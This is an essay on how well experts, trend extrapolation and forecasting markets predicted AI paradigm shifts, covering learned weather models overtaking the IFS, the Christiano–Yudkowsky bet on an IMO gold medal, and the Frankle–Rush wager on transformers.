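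In November 2022, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie et al., 2022) reported that a Huawei model beat the IFS, the European weather centre's physics-based model, on every variable compared, for forecasts from one hour to a week ahead. A month later, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) presented a Google DeepMind model that makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast also outperformed the IFS on many measures.

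| Date | Model | Error at 3 days | Error at 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Simple neural network | 626 | 757 |
| 2020 | Weyn and colleagues | 373 | 611 |
| August 2020 | Best networks of Rasp and Thuerey | 268 | 499 |
| February 2022 | FourCastNet, average of 100 forecasts | – | 462.5 |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather | – | 296.7 |
| For comparison | IFS | 154 | 334 |

Learned models overtook the IFS on this measure 27 months after Rasp and Thuerey called it unlikely and 21 months after Schultz and colleagues asked for breakthroughs.

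### What a trend would have predicted

At the end of 2021, the record contained only the three scores from 2020, and Keisler still named two models from that year as the best he knew of. The overtaking formula needs four yearly changes, so a forecaster could not have used it. They could have extended a straight line, but the answer would have depended almost entirely on the period used. The IFS error stays at 334 in this calculation because the benchmark uses stored forecasts from 2017 and 2018.

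| Period used for the slope | Yearly fall in log error | Predicted overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2020 | about 0.8 | early 2021 |
| February 2020 to December 2021 | 0.22 | late 2023 |
| The year 2021 alone | 0 | never |

To get odds from the middle row, the forecaster has to borrow a volatility. Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and volatility gives 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.22 = 0.19. Without autocorrelation, the steps for the end of 2022 are

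- gap at the end of 2021: −log(499/334) = −0.40
- expected gap a year later: −0.40 + 0.22 = −0.18
- standard deviation: 0.19 × √(1 + 1/1.9) = 0.23, where 1.9 is the length of the record in years
- ratio: −0.18/0.23 = −0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 22%.

The same calculation gives 54% for the end of 2023 and 69% for the end of 2024. There was about a one-in-ten chance of an error as low as Pangu-Weather's by the end of 2022, so the result was surprising but well within the range of the forecast.

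The formula therefore did better than the experts here. Rasp and Thuerey set no time limit, so although "unlikely" could mean 22%, their statement also covers the years for which the formula favours the learned models. Still, one success with a borrowed volatility is weak evidence for the method. The early trend was also steeper because the first score was deliberately easy to beat, as Rasp, Dueben and colleagues had meant their simple network only as a starting point.

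### Why the experts were too cautious

The experts worried mainly about a shortage of data. Forty years of hourly weather is about 350,000 snapshots, but neighbouring hours are so alike that the record may contain only about 15,000 distinct weather situations. Rasp and Thuerey saw their larger networks start to memorise the training data, and the gains from size levelled off.

Pangu-Weather was trained on nearly the same years, so a longer record can't explain its success. But it used a much finer grid, with about 500 times as many points at each height. Keisler suggests this might help because a network with a fine grid and short time steps mostly has to learn how air affects nearby air, whereas one with a coarse grid and long steps has to learn complicated patterns across whole continents. The local effects follow fairly simple laws, and every snapshot contains many examples of them. Keisler's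 own network showed no sign of memorising its training data.

There were signs of this in Rasp and Thuerey's own experiments. The error fell each time they made the grid finer, from cells of 22.5 degrees to 11.25 and then to 5.625. They noted that even finer grids might continue to help, but doubted there was enough data for the 10-kilometre resolution of the best physics-based models.

Training compute also grew. Each of Rasp and Thuerey's networks took about a day on one consumer GPU. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, each trained for 16 days on 192 GPUs, or about 12,000 GPU-days altogether. A forecaster who had asked in 2020 what would happen if a large company took up the problem might have expected a large improvement. More compute wasn't the whole explanation, though, since Keisler's model needed less than six GPU-days.

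Whether the success required fundamental breakthroughs is debatable. Bi and colleagues credit two ideas: treating height as a third dimension, and training one network to forecast 24 hours at a time, so that a week takes 7 steps instead of 28 and errors have fewer chances to accumulate. But GraphCast, a graph neural network, succeeded with a different design at almost the same time. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) argues that scaling up a general-purpose model is enough, without intricate designs or special training methods. If so, the experts were wrong to think that fundamental breakthroughs were needed.

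Bi and colleagues quote the 2021 remark about breakthroughs and add that the breakthrough came much earlier than expected. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Schultz and colleagues had asked whether neural networks could replace the entire forecasting process, including data assimilation, which turns scattered observations into a complete picture of the current atmosphere. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast replaced only the step that predicts the future atmosphere from the current one, and they started from data that a physics-based system had prepared.

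### How complete was the overtaking?

The learned models also had an advantage in the tests, because their starting data included observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, compared with three hours for a live forecast. According to Rasp and colleagues, this difference can change GraphCast's error by up to 5%. Pangu-Weather's lead over the IFS was 11%, so it would probably remain without this advantage.

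The choice of physics-based forecast to compare against matters more. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts something close to the average of the possible outcomes, so its maps get smoother as the forecast gets longer. The European centre also runs 50 slightly different simulations, and their average is smooth for the same reason. This average had a lower error than the single-forecast learned models beyond three to six days, depending on the variable. Someone who had bet on five-day forecasts in 2022 could have won or lost depending on whether the learned models were compared with a single simulation or with the average.

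Since then, learned models have improved at giving probabilities as well. The model in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* beats both the IFS and GenCast, an earlier learned model, by a statistically significant margin on most variables.

Learned models also forecast hurricanes and typhoons well. In a test on storms from 2018, Bi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather predicted Typhoon Yutu's path to the Philippines 48 hours before the European centre's high-resolution forecast did, though that is a single storm. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a hurricane model from Google DeepMind was among the most accurate at predicting storm tracks.

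Neural networks have not completely replaced physics-based models in weather forecasting. For extreme rainfall, *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* describes neural networks mainly as a way to correct and refine those models' output. The networks can't fully correct a forecast that started from an inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere's state.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

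Nobody had estimated the challenger's chances in weather forecasting, but the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano gave probabilities for a different question. In late 2021 they debated whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt. Christiano expected AI to have large economic effects well before it became powerful enough to transform the world, because slightly weaker systems would come first. Yudkowsky thought AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before it became extremely powerful.

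Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because many near-term events were consistent with both their views. They did disagree about when an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% probability that this would happen by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests.

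In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest.

The result favours Yudkowsky, but only a little. The likelihood ratio is the probability he gave to the event divided by the probability Christiano gave to it:

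0.16/0.08 = 2.

Now that an AI has won gold, an observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should favour Yudkowsky's judgement by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92 = 0.91, shifting the observer only to 48% against 52%. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is the same factor of two. Moving from even odds to 99% would take about seven such results, and they would have to be independent. Medals in mathematics and programming, for example, might not be independent, because both might come from the same advance in reasoning models.

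The factor of two is evidence about the two forecasters, and weaker evidence about their theories. Christiano could be right that progress is gradual but have underestimated its speed. The scores fit that reading fairly well. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they took up to three days on some problems and the contest allows four and a half hours for three problems.

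The method changed between the two contests. For the 2024 systems, people translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems searched for proofs in that language that a computer could check. The 2025 models were reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. The challenge that had prompted the forecasts required formal proofs, so its organisers had expected a different approach to win. The score rose by only seven points that year, so a change of paradigm can be hard to see in a record of performance.

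### A wager on the transformer

The best-known bet on an AI paradigm is between two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet, in the wording quoted by Manifold, that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Rush bet against him. The stake is a charitable donation of company equity.

As of 5 December 2026, the wager is still open. The evidence favours Frankle on any broad reading of "Transformer-like", because no attention-free model performs close to the best models. It is harder to judge who is ahead on a narrow reading, because the strongest open-weight model is a hybrid and the designs of the best proprietary models are secret.

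Rush seems to favour a broad reading. One of the market's participants asked him about mixture-of-experts models and reported that he would count them as long as the experts are transformers. Another participant gave a vaguer answer to a question about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, saying that such a model would count if the parts added to the transformer would not be breakthroughs on their own. That leaves room for dispute about layers that took researchers years to develop.

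Press forecasts of the transformer's decline have been half right. In *Could State Space Models Kill Large Language Models?*, Palazzolo suggested that transformers might soon lose their appeal and that state space models, a family of recurrent designs, were perhaps the most promising challenger. Leading models did add related recurrent layers, but they used them alongside attention. In June 2026, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI because it improves smoothly with more data and compute.

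### Why two forecasting sites disagree

Metaculus collects probability estimates from forecasters, and Manifold runs prediction markets in play money. Their questions about the transformer have the same deadline but very different probabilities.

| Site | Date of the stored copy | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 13 | 72% |
| Metaculus | not known | 16 | 90% |
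| Metaculus | October 2025 | 19 | 98% |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 126 | 56% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 129 | 64% |

The obvious difference in wording makes the gap harder to explain. Metaculus's question is about "transformer models", while Manifold's is about a "Transformer-like" model. Manifold's condition should be easier to satisfy, so its probability should be higher.

Disagreement over whether hybrids count as transformers could account for the whole gap between the two sites. Suppose all forecasters give a 50% chance that ordinary transformers will lead, 48% that hybrids will, and 2% that something without attention will. A forecaster who is certain that hybrids count as transformers gives 50% + 48% = 98%. One who thinks there is only a 30% chance that the judges will count them gives 50% + 0.3 × 48% = 64%. These inputs are chosen to match the two sites, but they are plausible, given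 Interconnects' even odds that at least one leading closed model has recurrent layers.

Thin trading is the other likely reason. Someone who was 98% sure could have bought "yes" shares at 64% in April 2026 and expected a profit of about 53% by January. Traders in a busy real-money market would quickly push the price up, but Manifold uses play money, and only three new participants had joined since August. Metaculus's figure is not robust either. It comes from 19 people and rose by 26 points in about a year as six more joined.

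At least one trader sold his "no" shares for a reason unrelated to definitions. He had come to expect researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. On this view, the transformer will keep its lead partly because the next change of paradigm will be in how developers train models.

Related questions show how much the definition matters. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if attention layers do most of the combining of information from different tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Kimi K3 would qualify easily because Kimi Delta Attention is a kind of linear attention. If only ordinary attention counted, it would probably fail, since only 24 of its 93 layers use it. The market's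 probability was 44%, although it concerns a much more distant event.

Only ten traders had bet on Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027 use a transformer-like architecture?*, and they put the chance at 63%. Its creator lists the modifications that are allowed and will personally judge which model is the most capable. Six traders had put the chance at 15% on Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* That question requires transformers to lose their lead in most major fields and in actual use, which is much harder than losing it in language benchmarks.

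The broadest definition is in Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which is about language modelling in December 2025. In a late copy of the question, the forecast from 66 forecasters was 94%. Almost any hybrid is "derived" from the transformer, so a high probability is compatible with a large change in how the models work.

### What surveys of experts measure

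Surveys reach more experts than these markets do, but their questions are less directly about which paradigm will outperform another. A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

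That strong majority can't be converted into a probability that one paradigm will overtake another, because the question included no date or rival paradigm. A respondent could believe that AGI needs a new paradigm and also that transformers will lead every benchmark until 2040, because nobody will find the new paradigm before then. "Current approaches" is also unclear. The report came out six months after the first reasoning model, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on a transformer was a current approach or a new one.

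In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies, so a survey with more company researchers might have given a figure lower than 76%.

In an earlier survey, from 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked several hundred language-processing researchers a more precise question, which was whether existing techniques, scaled up with the resources that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, but on average the researchers had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. Since even people in the field greatly overestimated support for this view, a forecaster who relies on the apparent mood among experts may be wrong about what the experts believe.
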